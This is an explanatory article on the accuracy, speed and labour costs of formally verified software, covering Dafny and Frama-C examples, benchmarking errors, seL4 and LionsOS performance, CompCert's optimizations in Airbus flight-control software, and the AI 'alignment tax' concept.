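# Accuracy and speed costs of certified and formally verified systems

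## What verification can cost and how the cost is measured

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program or model meets a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, whereas testing covers only a sample. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code and file systems, and machine-learning researchers have used related methods on image classifiers. Verification can result in a slower program or a less accurate model, or require years of work by specialists. How large these drawbacks appear depends heavily on what one compares the verified system with.

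### A proof about a very short function

The absolute value of a number is the number itself if it is zero or more, and its negation otherwise. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses this function as its first worked example. A version with a full specification looks like this:

```
method Abs(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures n >= 0 ==> r == n
  ensures n < 0 ==> r == -n
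{
  if n >= 0 { r := n; } else { r := -n; }
}
```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification, and the arrow means "implies". The verifier rejects the program unless it can prove that both lines hold for every integer. The guide starts with a weaker specification, which requires only that the result is never negative. The correct function satisfies it, but so does a function that always returns 0, so a proof of the weaker specification would not show that the function is correct.

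*Specification and Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013) uses the same example in C, where the proof fails. A 32-bit integer in C runs from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, so the most negative value has no positive counterpart and negating it overflows. A tester could easily miss this one input out of about 4.3 billion. The tutorial repairs the function with a precondition, a rule that callers must never pass that value. The proof then succeeds, but everyone who calls the function has to show that they follow the rule. Even for a function this small, the programmer has to choose between restricting the inputs and using unlimited integers like Dafny's, which avoid the overflow but are generally slower than the processor's own arithmetic.

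With the precondition in place, the proof rules out every wrong result and every overflow, but not faults that the specification leaves open. In another exercise, Kosmatov and colleagues specify a function that should return the larger of two numbers stored in memory. A version that overwrites both numbers with zero and returns zero also satisfies the specification, which does not forbid changing them.

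For functions this small, an automatic solver finds the proof. Larger systems usually need a proof assistant, which lets people write proofs and checks every step. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Lean are the best-known examples.

### Proofs, run-time checks and certificates for trained models

A proof completed before a program is used adds no running time of its own. According to Dafny course notes from the University of Maryland, the compiler erases the specification after the verifier has used it, so the specification is never executed. When a verified program runs slower than a rival, the cause is in the code. The programmers may have chosen a simpler data structure because it was easier to reason about, or left out an optimization they could not prove correct. Verification can also make a program faster, since a proof that an array index always stays in range allows the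 compiler to remove the runtime check.

A run-time check tests a condition while the program runs, and stops the program or reports a violation if the condition fails. In the C function above, it would compare the input with the most negative integer before each negation. This check takes a minute to write and needs no proof, but the comparison adds running time to every call. The check also detects bad input without preventing it from arriving, which helps little if the program is steering a vehicle, for example.

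Trained models need a different approach, because nobody can write down a specification for "this picture shows a cat". Researchers instead prove a narrower property, that no change to a given picture, up to a stated size, alters the classifier's label. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and with such a proof. Each proof covers only one picture, and the proofs tend to succeed only on networks that developers have trained with them in mind. That training can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

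### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | Usual measure | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | Percentage points of correct answers on unaltered inputs | Users of the model | At every use |
| Slower running | Overhead against an unverified baseline | Whoever runs the program | At every run |
| Compute spent on certifying | Processor time per certificate, or extra training time | The developer, or the operator if each new input needs its own certificate | Before release, or at every output |
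| Missing features | What the verified version cannot do | Users, and engineers who work around the gap | At adoption and afterwards |
| Proof labour | Person-years, or lines of proof per line of code | The developer | Before release, and again after changes |

Whether verification work is done once or repeated for every answer matters as much as the amount of work. A proof that takes ten person-years is expensive for a program with one user, but adds almost nothing per copy to the expense of a program on a billion phones. If every answer needs a certificate that takes a minute to compute, wider use does not reduce the time per answer.

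A cost in features can also become a cost in labour. AbsInt's *User Story*, a customer account published by the company that sells the verified compiler CompCert, contains a small example. Bit fields are a feature of C that packs several small values into one machine word. CompCert does not support them by default, and a user who switches them on loses the proof that the compilation is correct. The customer replaced every bit field in the program, which took a few days or weeks of labour that no speed benchmark would have recorded.

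### Units, and how they mislead

If the unverified program takes time T₀ for a task and the verified one takes T₁, the slowdown is T₁/T₀ and the overhead is T₁/T₀ − 1. Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests per second without verification and 500 with it. Throughput falls by 50%, but processor time per request rises from 1 millisecond to 2, which is a 2x slowdown and a 100% overhead. The overhead is close to the percentage loss in throughput when the loss is small (10% less throughput is an 11% overhead) and much larger when the loss is large (90% less throughput is a 900% overhead).

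Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney who worked on the verified kernel seL4, keeps a list of benchmarking mistakes called *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*. If a security measure lengthens a task from 60 to 80 seconds, he writes, the degradation is 33%, because the increase should be divided by the original time. Dividing by the new time gives 25%, which understates the slowdown. One published paper made this mistake when it reported an "82.89% slowdown" for a system call that had gone from 0.39 to 2.28 microseconds. The overhead was about 485%, and the paper's authors later issued a correction.

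Throughput loss can be converted to overhead only if the processor was the bottleneck both before and after the change. Heiser gives the case of a network program that loses 10% of its throughput while the processor goes from 60% busy to fully busy. Using the spare capacity limits the throughput loss, but the processor time per unit of data, calculated as processor load divided by throughput, rises by 85%. In lecture slides titled *Performance* (2025), Heiser therefore recommends reporting processing time per unit of data. A rise from 2 to 4.4 microseconds per kilobyte is a 120% overhead, even if throughput barely changes.

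Some of these errors may be deliberate. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), a study of evaluations in systems security, does not speculate about causes. But it reports that reviewers at paper selection meetings often complain that researchers do whatever it takes to keep their reported overhead below fairly arbitrary thresholds.

### Single operations and whole systems

A microbenchmark times one operation, such as a single call to the operating system, while a whole-system benchmark times a realistic job, such as serving web pages for an hour. The two can give very different overheads for the same software. Suppose that verification doubles the time a system call takes. A program that spent 2% of its time in such calls then takes 2% longer, and one that spent 40% takes 40% longer. If nothing else changes, the overhead on the whole job is the overhead on the operation multiplied by the operation's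 share of the baseline time.

Microbenchmarks can also make a system look faster than it is in real use. A verified file system might match its rival on a single write but be much slower on a mail server, because it handles requests one at a time and the rival handles many together. Heiser accepts conclusions drawn from microbenchmarks alone only in rare cases where everyone agrees that one operation is critical. His example is message passing between programs in a microkernel, a minimal operating-system kernel, where it was long a known bottleneck.

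### The choice of baseline

The measured cost of verification can depend heavily on the baseline, as an invented example shows. A control program must finish a calculation many times per second. The calculation takes 10 milliseconds with the best unverified compiler and 12 with a verified one. But the safety authority does not accept the best unverified compiler, because it optimizes by rearranging the code, which might introduce errors that nobody can trace. The only unverified compiler the authority accepts is an older one with optimization switched off, and with it the calculation takes 24 milliseconds.

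A program built with the verified compiler runs in 12 milliseconds. Its overhead is 20% against the fastest rival's 10 milliseconds (12/10 − 1) and −50% against the permitted rival's 24 milliseconds (12/24 − 1). The first figure applies to a company free to use any compiler, which gets the proof in exchange for 20% more processor time. The second applies to the regulated company, which cannot use the fastest compiler and halves its program's running time by using the verified one.

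In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues evaluated CompCert for Airbus flight-control software, where the established practice was to run unoptimized code. The customer in AbsInt's account reported that CompCert cut execution time by about 50% compared with GCC, a widely used free compiler, with its optimization turned off. That figure is useful to a firm that would otherwise ship unoptimized code, but it does not show how CompCert compares with GCC at full optimization. Criteria other than speed may also decide whether a compiler is accepted for such work. In another AbsInt *User story*, the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen requires a structured development process, sufficient evidence of reliable operation and a good record among users.

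Comparisons can also mislead when the baseline is out of date. Heiser describes a paper that improves on the state of the art by 20%, followed by a later one that claims 22% over the same old baseline, when the real advance is about 2%. Similarly, the measured overhead of a verified program becomes outdated if unverified alternatives get faster after the proof is finished. Configuration also affects the results. Heiser suspects that one group measured his system with its debugging features left on, which slows it massively. An overhead figure is hard to interpret without the workload, hardware, settings and date.

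### The alignment tax

These measurements also interest AI safety researchers because of a concept called the alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the term to a talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is as competent as possible. The tax is the gap between the two, which he called "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Some authors call it the safety tax.

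Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher. Two years earlier, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Yudkowsky had argued that developing an aligned system requires extra code and testing and cannot always follow the fastest route. He proposed that this would add at least 50% to development time or two years, whichever is less. He argued partly by analogy with other engineering under strict demands, including NASA software written at about 100 times the usual cost per line.

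Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the concept up in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model, a development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay. Lost accuracy, slower running and missing features in verified software correspond to the performance tax, while proof labour adds to both development cost and delay. Leike also proposed to express lost performance as the extra computing needed to win it back. A model that must always make two attempts and keep the better one pays a 100% tax, the same unit as a 100% overhead. (The essay puts four attempts on a tenth of all tasks at 40%. Counted the same way it should be 30%, since only three of the four attempts are extra.)

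How large a tax is tolerable depends on how the AI system is used. Leike's essay suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor, while a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete in a market. The size of the tax can also change which policies help. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model competing developers and define the tax as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Each developer divides its computing between performance and safety, and a parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If safety and performance respond equally to extra computing and the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely when θ is below 1 and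 more likely when it is above 1. This result depends on the model's assumed equations, but it explains why people want to measure the tax.

Developers have measured how ordinary alignment methods affect performance. OpenAI found that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, did somewhat worse on standard tests, though according to Leike's essay such training sometimes raises scores. But this training comes with no guarantee, so these results tell us little about how much accuracy or speed a system would lose by having one. Verified software has a guarantee, and often an unverified counterpart does much the same job on the same hardware, so the two can be compared directly. Certified classifiers are even more like the AI systems in question because they are trained neural networks. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI, meaning AI whose outputs or actions carry a checkable proof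 or a proven bound on risk, want guarantees of this general kind for far more capable systems.

The comparison is incomplete. In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the tax in Christiano's scheme applies to making a system try to do the right thing, not to making it competent. A proof that a program never overflows concerns competence. Shah added that verification may still be needed to make the alignment itself reliable, and the record of verified systems is evidence about that part of the tax.

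## The seL4 microkernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In Linux it contains device drivers, file systems and network code, so a fault in any of them can crash the machine. A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions, such as memory protection, scheduling and communication. Everything else runs in ordinary processes that the microkernel isolates from one another. seL4 is a microkernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The version that Blackham, Shi and colleagues examined in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011) had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

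Isolation makes communication slower. When a Linux program writes to a file, it makes one system call, and inside the kernel the file system calls the disk driver as an ordinary function. On a microkernel, the program sends a message to a file-system process, which sends another to a driver process, and the replies return the same way. For each message, the processor has to enter the kernel, switch to another process's memory map and leave the kernel. A system under heavy network load can do this hundreds of thousands of times per second, which is why people judge microkernels mainly by the speed of this inter-process communication (IPC).

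seL4's central proof establishes that the C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. It follows that the kernel never crashes and that every system call eventually returns. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, list further proofs that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality between processes, and that the compiled binary has the same meaning as the C code. The proofs assume correct hardware, cover only some configurations, and do not concern speed.

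According to seL4's performance page, the developers aimed from the start to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. They seem to have succeeded. Blackham and colleagues report that seL4's IPC, with code and data already in the processor's cache, came within 10% of a heavily optimized assembly version in OKL4 2.1, a related but unverified kernel. This is probably the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much verification slowed the kernel, although some of the gap may come from using C instead of assembly.

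### Current message-passing speeds

The performance page, which the project last generated on 17 November 2026, gives these average times in processor cycles for the default configuration:

| Processor | Clock | IPC call | IPC reply | Notify | Interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A9 (32-bit) | 1.0 GHz | 372 | 354 | 942 | 728 |
| Arm Cortex-A57 | 1.9 GHz | 419 | 431 | 1,060 | 884 |
| Intel Haswell i7-4770 | 3.4 GHz | 790 | 653 | 1,496 | 1,686 |
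| Intel Skylake i7-6700, no Meltdown mitigation | 3.4 GHz | 741 | 597 | 754 | 1,648 |
| RISC-V U54 | 1.5 GHz | 744 | 751 | 1,177 | 988 |

"IPC call" is the time a client needs to invoke a server in a different address space on the same core, and "IPC reply" is the time for the server's answer. A round trip is the sum of the two, or 726 cycles on the Cortex-A9 and 1,338 on the Skylake. "Notify" is the time to send a signal to a process of higher priority. The last column gives the time to start an interrupt handler that runs outside the kernel, in a different address space from the program it interrupts. Measured in time, which also depends on clock speed, a call takes 372 nanoseconds on the Cortex-A9 and about 218 on the Skylake.

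The Skylake figure also leaves out a protection that many users need. Meltdown is an attack that reads kernel memory through a flaw in the processor, and the usual defence gives the kernel and user programs separate memory maps. In *SkyBridge*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2019) timed an empty system call on a Skylake at 181 cycles without this defence and 431 with it. The defence may also explain much of the change on the Haswell chip. *Microkernel Performance Metrics*, a historical table from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists 301 cycles for a one-way message on that chip in 2013, with a 32-bit kernel. The current figure of 790 is for a 64-bit kernel with the defence on.

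The seL4 project describes these costs as "on the order of normal function calls in monolithic systems". That description is generous, since *Akira* (2026), which presents a configurable operating system, measured only 25 cycles for a direct call between two components in the same protection domain.

### Is seL4 two to ten times faster?

The project claims that seL4 outperforms any other microkernel by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks, but does not publish measurements of its rivals. Gernot Heiser (2020) explained on the seL4 mailing list that people might not believe such measurements, and that his group might fail to get the best performance from other systems. He pointed instead to tests by Mi and colleagues, who ran seL4, Fiasco.OC (the kernel of the L4Re system) and Google's Zircon on the same Skylake machine.

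Two other sources allow rougher comparisons. L4Re's *Performance Overview* gives the project's own figures. In *safeL4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seL4's benchmark suite on a Raspberry Pi with Cortex-A53 cores, which L4Re's list also includes.

| Test | seL4 (cycles) | Other kernel (cycles) | Ratio | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip on one core | 986 | Fiasco.OC 2,717 | 2.8 | Yes |
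| Round trip on one core | 986 | Zircon 8,157 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Round trip between cores | 6,764 | Fiasco.OC 8,440 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Round trip between cores | 6,764 | Zircon 20,099 | 3.0 | Yes |
| One way, Cortex-A53 | 249 | L4Re 691 | 2.8 | Partly: same core design, different boards and test programs |
| One way, Intel | 741 | L4Re 1,172 | 1.6 | No: Skylake desktop chip against a Xeon Gold 6248R |

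The claim holds for messages on a single core, the case seL4's developers have optimized most. For messages between cores, the sender has to interrupt the other core, which alone takes 1,913 cycles, and seL4's lead over Fiasco.OC shrinks to about 25%. *Akira* offers some independent support. Its message path was over 6 times faster than seL4's and up to 37 times faster than Zircon's, so Zircon took roughly six times as long as seL4.

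Mi and colleagues trace the differences in speed to the design of each kernel. Zircon copies every message twice and may run its scheduler in the process, and Fiasco.OC may stop to handle deferred requests. Verification does not account for these differences, but the comparison shows that it did not prevent seL4 from being faster than two well-known unverified kernels.

It is harder to say whether seL4 is the fastest of all. Mi and colleagues also modified seL4 so that a process can switch directly to another's address space without entering the kernel, which cut a round trip from 986 to 396 cycles. *Akira* gets its advantage from memory keys, a processor feature that changes which memory a program can access without switching address spaces. The paper classes this as a weaker boundary than separate address spaces, so the factor of six partly reflects weaker protection.

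Such tests can easily go wrong, as they did in an April 2024 dispute about QNX, a commercial microkernel system. A developer measured about 12 microseconds for a round trip on seL4, or some 38,000 cycles on the 3.2 GHz processor used. Heiser replied that a round trip takes under 900 cycles (1,300 to 1,450 on Intel chips, judging by the project's current tables), so the test must have measured something else. The developer had run seL4 in a virtual machine, and the server used two separate system calls where seL4 offers a faster combined one. The QNX test measured a different operation, a 100-byte write to a null device. Heiser estimated that the wrong system calls would only double the time, so most of the gap remains unexplained, and the test is not a reliable comparison of seL4 and QNX.

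### How the proof shaped the kernel

seL4's developers planned for verification before they wrote the C code. They first built a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and then wrote the C version by hand for speed. The proof runs in two steps, from the C code to the prototype and from the prototype to the abstract specification.

Interrupts were a major constraint. Many real-time kernels are fully preemptible, so an interrupt can stop them almost anywhere. Verifying such a kernel means showing that every possible interruption leaves its data consistent, which creates a huge number of cases. Nobody had completed such a proof when Blackham and colleagues wrote in 2011. seL4 instead keeps interrupts switched off while the kernel runs. Long operations contain a few preemption points, where the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt and, if it finds one, postpones the rest of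 its work. Almost all kernel code can then run without being interrupted.

The seL4 kernel also never stores function pointers at run time or passes pointers to variables on its stack. It leaves memory allocation to user programs, so the code that decides which memory to hand out is outside the proof. Blackham and colleagues attribute many of these properties to the requirements of verification, though the wish to isolate resources securely also played a part.

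To keep messages fast, the developers added a separate path through the kernel, called the fastpath. It handles the most common messages, those that fit into the processor's registers and transfer no access rights, and it skips the scheduler. Blackham and colleagues report that it makes these operations about ten times faster on average. But the kernel now has two implementations of the same operation, and both have to be correct.

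Mi and colleagues' breakdown of a one-way message on the Skylake gives an upper bound on how much the restrictions could have slowed seL4. The message took 493 cycles. Entering and leaving the kernel took 209 of these and switching address spaces took 186, and any kernel that isolates processes in this way has to do both. seL4's own checks and bookkeeping took the other 98. If all 98 were waste caused by verification, an ideal unverified kernel would still take only 20% less time. The real loss must be smaller, because an unverified kernel also has to check access rights and find the receiver.

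### Worst-case interrupt latency

A system that controls a brake or a motor must respond within a fixed time, so its longest delay matters as well as its average speed. seL4 increases that delay by keeping interrupts off. Blackham and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the delay for a Cortex-A8 processor at 800 MHz. Their tool expanded all function calls in the compiled kernel, which gave about 400,000 blocks of code, and searched every path through them for the slowest.

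In a "closed" system, where the designer controls all the software and avoids creating or deleting kernel objects at critical times, the latency bound was 492 microseconds, or about 394,000 cycles. In an "open" system, where untrusted programs may make any system call, it was 1.74 milliseconds. The paper puts typical latencies of fully preemptible kernels at tens or hundreds of cycles, but these are not proven limits.

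Much of the bound comes from caution in the analysis. When the researchers reproduced the worst paths on real hardware, the system call and interrupt delivery together took about 60 microseconds in the closed case and 318 in the open case. Their model had to assume worst-case behavior from a cache that replaces its contents at random. They had also switched off the second-level cache and branch prediction, which slowed the processor.

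Still, some of the delay comes from the proof. The slowest path in the open system deletes a record of up to 1,024 address spaces without pausing. Pausing partway would leave a half-deleted object that every other kernel operation and the entire proof would have to allow for, so shortening the delay requires more proof work. The researchers added some preemption points to object creation and deletion, but verification of those changes was unfinished at publication. They also replaced a scheduling shortcut that was fast on average but could leave the kernel clearing a long queue of blocked threads. The replacement kept IPC fast.

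The restrictions also helped here by making the kernel simple enough to analyse. An earlier attempt to find a safe bound for L4 Pistachio, an unverified relative of seL4, failed because of unstructured code, embedded assembly and context switching. Blackham and colleagues describe theirs as the first full analysis of interrupt response for a kernel with memory protection. A designer who needs a guaranteed response time may prefer a kernel with a bound of half a millisecond to one that usually responds in a microsecond but has no known bound.

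### Whole systems built on seL4

Nobody uses a kernel on its own, so most users care about the speed of the complete system. To isolate the effect of splitting software into processes, Mi and colleagues built a small database on seL4 with a client, an encryption server and a storage server. An operation on 16-byte entries took 2,707 cycles with all three in one address space and 7,929 cycles with them in separate processes, an overhead of 193%. With 1,024-byte entries the overhead was 40%, because the useful work took longer while the number of messages stayed the same.

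More than half of the extra time for the small entries was indirect. A third version kept everything in one address space but added a delay equal to the direct overhead of each message, and took 4,735 cycles. The researchers attribute the remaining 3,194 cycles to kernel code and data that push the programs' data out of the processor's caches. All three versions ran on the same kernel, so the whole overhead comes from isolation.

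Xu and colleagues compared seL4 with safeL4, an unverified kernel written in the programming language Rust. safeL4 keeps components apart through the compiler's type checks instead of hardware, so a message is little more than a function call. A call took 32 cycles on safeL4 against 249 on seL4, and a reply took 12 against 268. But across the full benchmark suite, safeL4 was only 1.9 times faster on average, and on a database workload with SQLite it was only 14% faster. seL4 had an advantage in the database test because the database, file system and drivers shared one address space and exchanged no messages. In exchange for safeL4's speed, users have to trust the Rust compiler to keep components apart.

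Earlier operating systems that were split into components were slower than conventional ones. Heiser and colleagues cite the Flux OSKit, which had 13% less network throughput and 45% more latency, and SawMill, which divided Linux into components on a microkernel and lost about 18% of its performance in file-system tests. Their own operating system for embedded devices, LionsOS, runs on seL4 and divides the work much more finely. In the talk *Why change the kernel ...?* (2025), Heiser counted 15 context switches for each network packet in LionsOS and two in Linux.

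LionsOS was still faster than Linux. Heiser and colleagues sent packets over a 1 Gb/s connection to a board with Arm Cortex-A53 cores, which sent each one back. On a single core, LionsOS handled the full load with about a third of the processor free, while Linux 6.1 used the whole core at about 500 Mb/s. Round trips were three to ten times faster on LionsOS. On an Intel Xeon with a 10 Gb/s connection, Linux reached its limit at 4 Gb/s, while LionsOS handled the full load with about 20% of the core free. Slides for a later talk, Heiser's *TS R&D Update* (2025), show that the two systems' processor time per byte on the Arm board differed by a factor of 1.8 to 3.5, depending on the load.

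To test how much IPC contributes to this advantage, the researchers added or removed time at every system call. Subtracting the 493 cycles that a seL4 message directly takes barely changed performance. When they added enough delay to imitate Zircon, the system still handled the load, but only just. Inserting an extra component that only passed packets along was "almost invisible" in the results. At high load, each process handles up to two dozen packets every time it wakes, which spreads the time taken by a switch across them.

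This experiment also limits how much verification could have slowed the system. The 493 cycles include every instruction that proof-friendly code might have added to the fastpath, so on this workload those instructions must have a smaller effect than the fastpath as a whole. The LionsOS paper attributes the system's speed to simplicity. Its Ethernet driver for the Arm board has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in Linux. A microkernel does not guarantee good performance, since Genode, another highly modular system, reached only about 100 Mb/s on the same board.

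A participant in the forum thread *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels* describes several weaknesses in the comparison with Linux. LionsOS uses lwIP, a small network library that lacks many features of Linux's network code, so the test partly compares lwIP with that code. The similar benchmark that started the thread used only full-size packets, although control systems often send small ones. The participant had also written a voice-communication program that could run on either system and estimated, without measuring exactly, that seL4 handled about four times as much load. LionsOS itself has no proof yet, and it relies on a variant of seL4 whose verification was still in progress in January 2025.

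LionsOS does not outperform Linux in every test. Using several cores raised its total processor load from 64% to 78% on the Arm board and almost doubled it on the Xeon. In a test that opened, read and closed small files, it was slower than Linux with more than five files because it doesn't cache directory entries. Closing files also took far longer. The designers keep each component small partly so that they can verify it later, which may have discouraged them from adding such a cache. If so, verification has slowed LionsOS in a way that measurements of the kernel alone would not show.

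## Verified compilers: CompCert and CakeML

seL4's main proof is about its C code, but a processor runs machine code. The compiler that translates one into the other can make mistakes, and such a miscompilation can silently turn a verified program into a faulty one. One way to rule this out is to prove the compiler correct for every program it may ever translate, as the developers of CompCert and CakeML did. Another is to leave the compiler unverified and check each translation afterwards, as the seL4 team does. A verified compiler can use only those optimizations that somebody has proved correct, so its output may run more slowly.

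### Semantic preservation

Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler for safety-critical software, and verified it in Rocq. The central theorem in CompCert's manual, called semantic preservation, concerns a source program S and the low-level program T that the compiler produces from it:

*If the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error, then every behaviour of T equals, or improves on, an allowed behaviour of S.*

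A program's behaviour here means the sequence of its inputs and outputs, its accesses to memory shared with hardware, and whether it finishes, runs forever or stops with an error. The source program S can have several allowed behaviours because the C standard leaves some choices open, such as the order of evaluation within an expression. The compiled program T improves on S if it does something else at a point where S would do something undefined, such as dividing by zero.

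The theorem does not cover running time or memory use. It also applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Its main use is to extend proofs about the source program S to the compiled program T. If someone has proved that S never sends a wrong command to a motor, then T never does either.

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, through eight intermediate languages that become more like machine code. Each pass has its own proof, which first defines when a state of the program before the pass matches a state of the program after it, for example when all variables have the same values. The proof then shows that both programs start in matching states, and that whenever the first takes a step, the second can reach a matching state with the same inputs and outputs. By induction, the two programs match for the whole run, and the 15 results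 together give the theorem.

Suppose a program stores a + b in x and later computes a + b again. An optimization called common subexpression elimination replaces the second calculation with a copy of x. Proving this correct requires showing that x still equals a + b whenever execution reaches the second calculation, regardless of the branches and loops taken.

Such proofs can be much longer than the code they are about. CompCert's pass for inlining, which replaces a function call with the body of the function, has about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof (Monniaux and Six, 2021, *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*). According to the CompCert manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified, including every optimization. The unverified 10% includes some early simplifications of the source code, as well as assembling and linking.

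### CompCert's speed compared with GCC

CompCert's developers describe the speed of the code it generates as "decent but not outstanding". The current manual compares that code with the output of GCC 11, released in 2021, and an older CompCert web page compares it with that of GCC 4. GCC's optimization levels range from -O0 (none) to -O3 (the most aggressive of those compared here).

| Baseline and processor | Against -O0 | Against -O1 | Against -O2 | Against -O3 |
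|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 11, 64-bit Arm Cortex-A72 | About twice as fast | About 10% slower | Not stated | Not stated |
| GCC 4, IBM Power7 | At least twice as fast | About 10% slower | 15% slower | 20% slower |

The gap at -O1 is the same in both comparisons, which suggests that CompCert has roughly kept up with GCC at that level, although the processors differ. Both figures are averages over mixed benchmarks, and CompCert does worse on programs with many matrix calculations because it lacks loop optimizations.

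Monniaux and Six looked for the causes on small numerical programs. One was loop-invariant code motion, which moves a calculation out of a loop if its result is the same every time. Another was strength reduction, which replaces a multiplication with a faster addition. To find element i of an array, a program multiplies i by the size of an element, but a loop that visits the elements in order can add that size each time. GCC can also convert a 32-bit loop counter to 64 bits once instead of at every iteration. On Intel-style processors, CompCert never uses the instructions that combine arithmetic with a memory access, though Monniaux and Six do not know how much time this adds.

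More proof work could add all of these optimizations, but at least one other would violate CompCert's theorem. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The C standard permits compilers to use this instruction even though the result may differ slightly. CompCert cannot, because under its theorem, compilation must not replace one well-defined value with another. Monniaux and Six disabled this optimization in GCC to make their comparison fair, so their figures exclude any speedup from it.

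### Adding optimizations with proofs

CompCert already had common subexpression elimination, but it could not carry information across the start of a loop. Monniaux and Six added a stronger version and combined it with a pass that puts a copy of a loop's first iteration before the loop. Any calculation that gives the same result in every iteration then happens once in the copy, and the new elimination pass removes it from the loop. The combination has the effect of loop-invariant code motion, but each pass needs only a fairly simple proof.

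They also avoided verifying the code that rearranges the loops. This untrusted code produces the new program and a map from each new instruction to the original instruction. A small verified checker then compares each pair of instructions and confirms that their successors correspond. A mistake in the untrusted code can make the program slower, but the checker will reject an incorrect result. CryptOpt, a tool for cryptographic code, also combines untrusted code with a verified checker.

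The following table gives the change in processor cycles on four processors. The "before" column is calculated from the two published averages.

| Processor | Effect of the new passes | Gap to GCC -O2 before | Gap after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A53 | −16% | +31% | +10% | −23% to +87% |
| Rocket (RISC-V) | −10% | +43% | +29% | 0% to +184% |
| Intel Xeon Gold 6138 | −21% | +53% | +21% | −3% to +189% |
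| Kalray KV3 | −11% | +21% | +8% | −13% to +88% |

The new passes closed about two-thirds of the gap on the Cortex-A53 but only a third on the Rocket, where the test system was unstable and sometimes crashed. The gaps are larger than the 15% on the older CompCert page partly because most of these benchmarks are tight numerical loops. Results vary widely between programs. On the Cortex-A53, the new passes made the matrix program cholesky as fast as with GCC -O2, but another program, dynprog, still took almost twice as long as with GCC. The passes hardly helped picosat, a larger program that solves logic problems, and it took about 38% longer than with GCC.

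The extra proof effort was modest. The new elimination pass has 2,700 lines, plus 1,500 for a supporting library. An earlier project had given CompCert similar abilities by adding a new intermediate representation, which took about 53,000 lines and made compilation slower. Another group proved a more general form of code motion correct in 2009, but it never became part of CompCert, partly because it ran too slowly on large functions.

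Every CompCert build in these measurements used an experimental scheduler, which reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting for earlier results. The table therefore does not show how much the scheduler contributed. The official CompCert keeps instructions roughly in source order, which is often slow on simple processors that cannot reorder them themselves, so its users should expect a larger gap.

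In the slides *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues (2023) present Chamois, a version of CompCert that includes this work. By then, Chamois also had verified strength reduction and could move memory writes out of loops. The slides repeat the averages from 2021, so they do not show how much these later additions helped.

### Flight-control software

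Airbus's baseline is unoptimized because of how the company produces and checks flight-control software. A tool generates most of this software from diagrams, as a long sequence of small building blocks such as additions and filters. Without optimization, the compiler always turns each kind of block into one of a few known patterns of instructions. Engineers can test every pattern thoroughly and then check that the finished program contains no others. An optimizing compiler would merge neighbouring blocks and create new patterns throughout the program.

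The practice wastes time because every block reads its inputs from memory and writes its result back. Adding two numbers takes two loads, an addition and a store. CompCert can often keep the numbers in the processor's registers, which leaves only the addition.

Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files for the MPC755, a type of processor used in flight control systems (*Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, 2011). They used an analysis tool to calculate worst-case execution time, an upper bound on running time, from the machine code. Regulators require this bound to show that every task finishes on time. The changes below are relative to the commercial compiler that Airbus used, with optimization off.

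| Build | Worst-case time | Code size | Cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert 1.7.1 | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% |
| Commercial compiler, optimized except for register use | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% |
| Commercial compiler, fully optimized | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% |

Almost the whole gain comes from better use of registers. The table shows both baselines from the invented example in the first section. CompCert reduced the time by 12% compared with the build Airbus could use, but had an overhead of about 8% compared with the fully optimized build (0.880/0.816 − 1).

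A 2012 follow-up study by Bedin França and colleagues used about 3,600 files and a newer CompCert. The average worst-case time per task fell by 10.6%. Among the slowest modules it fell by only 3.8%, since many of them spend most of their time communicating with hardware, which no compiler can speed up. For a few modules, CompCert's code was slower than the commercial compiler's unoptimized code. The researchers had not worked out how to satisfy the regulations with optimized code, so Airbus could not yet benefit from the gain.

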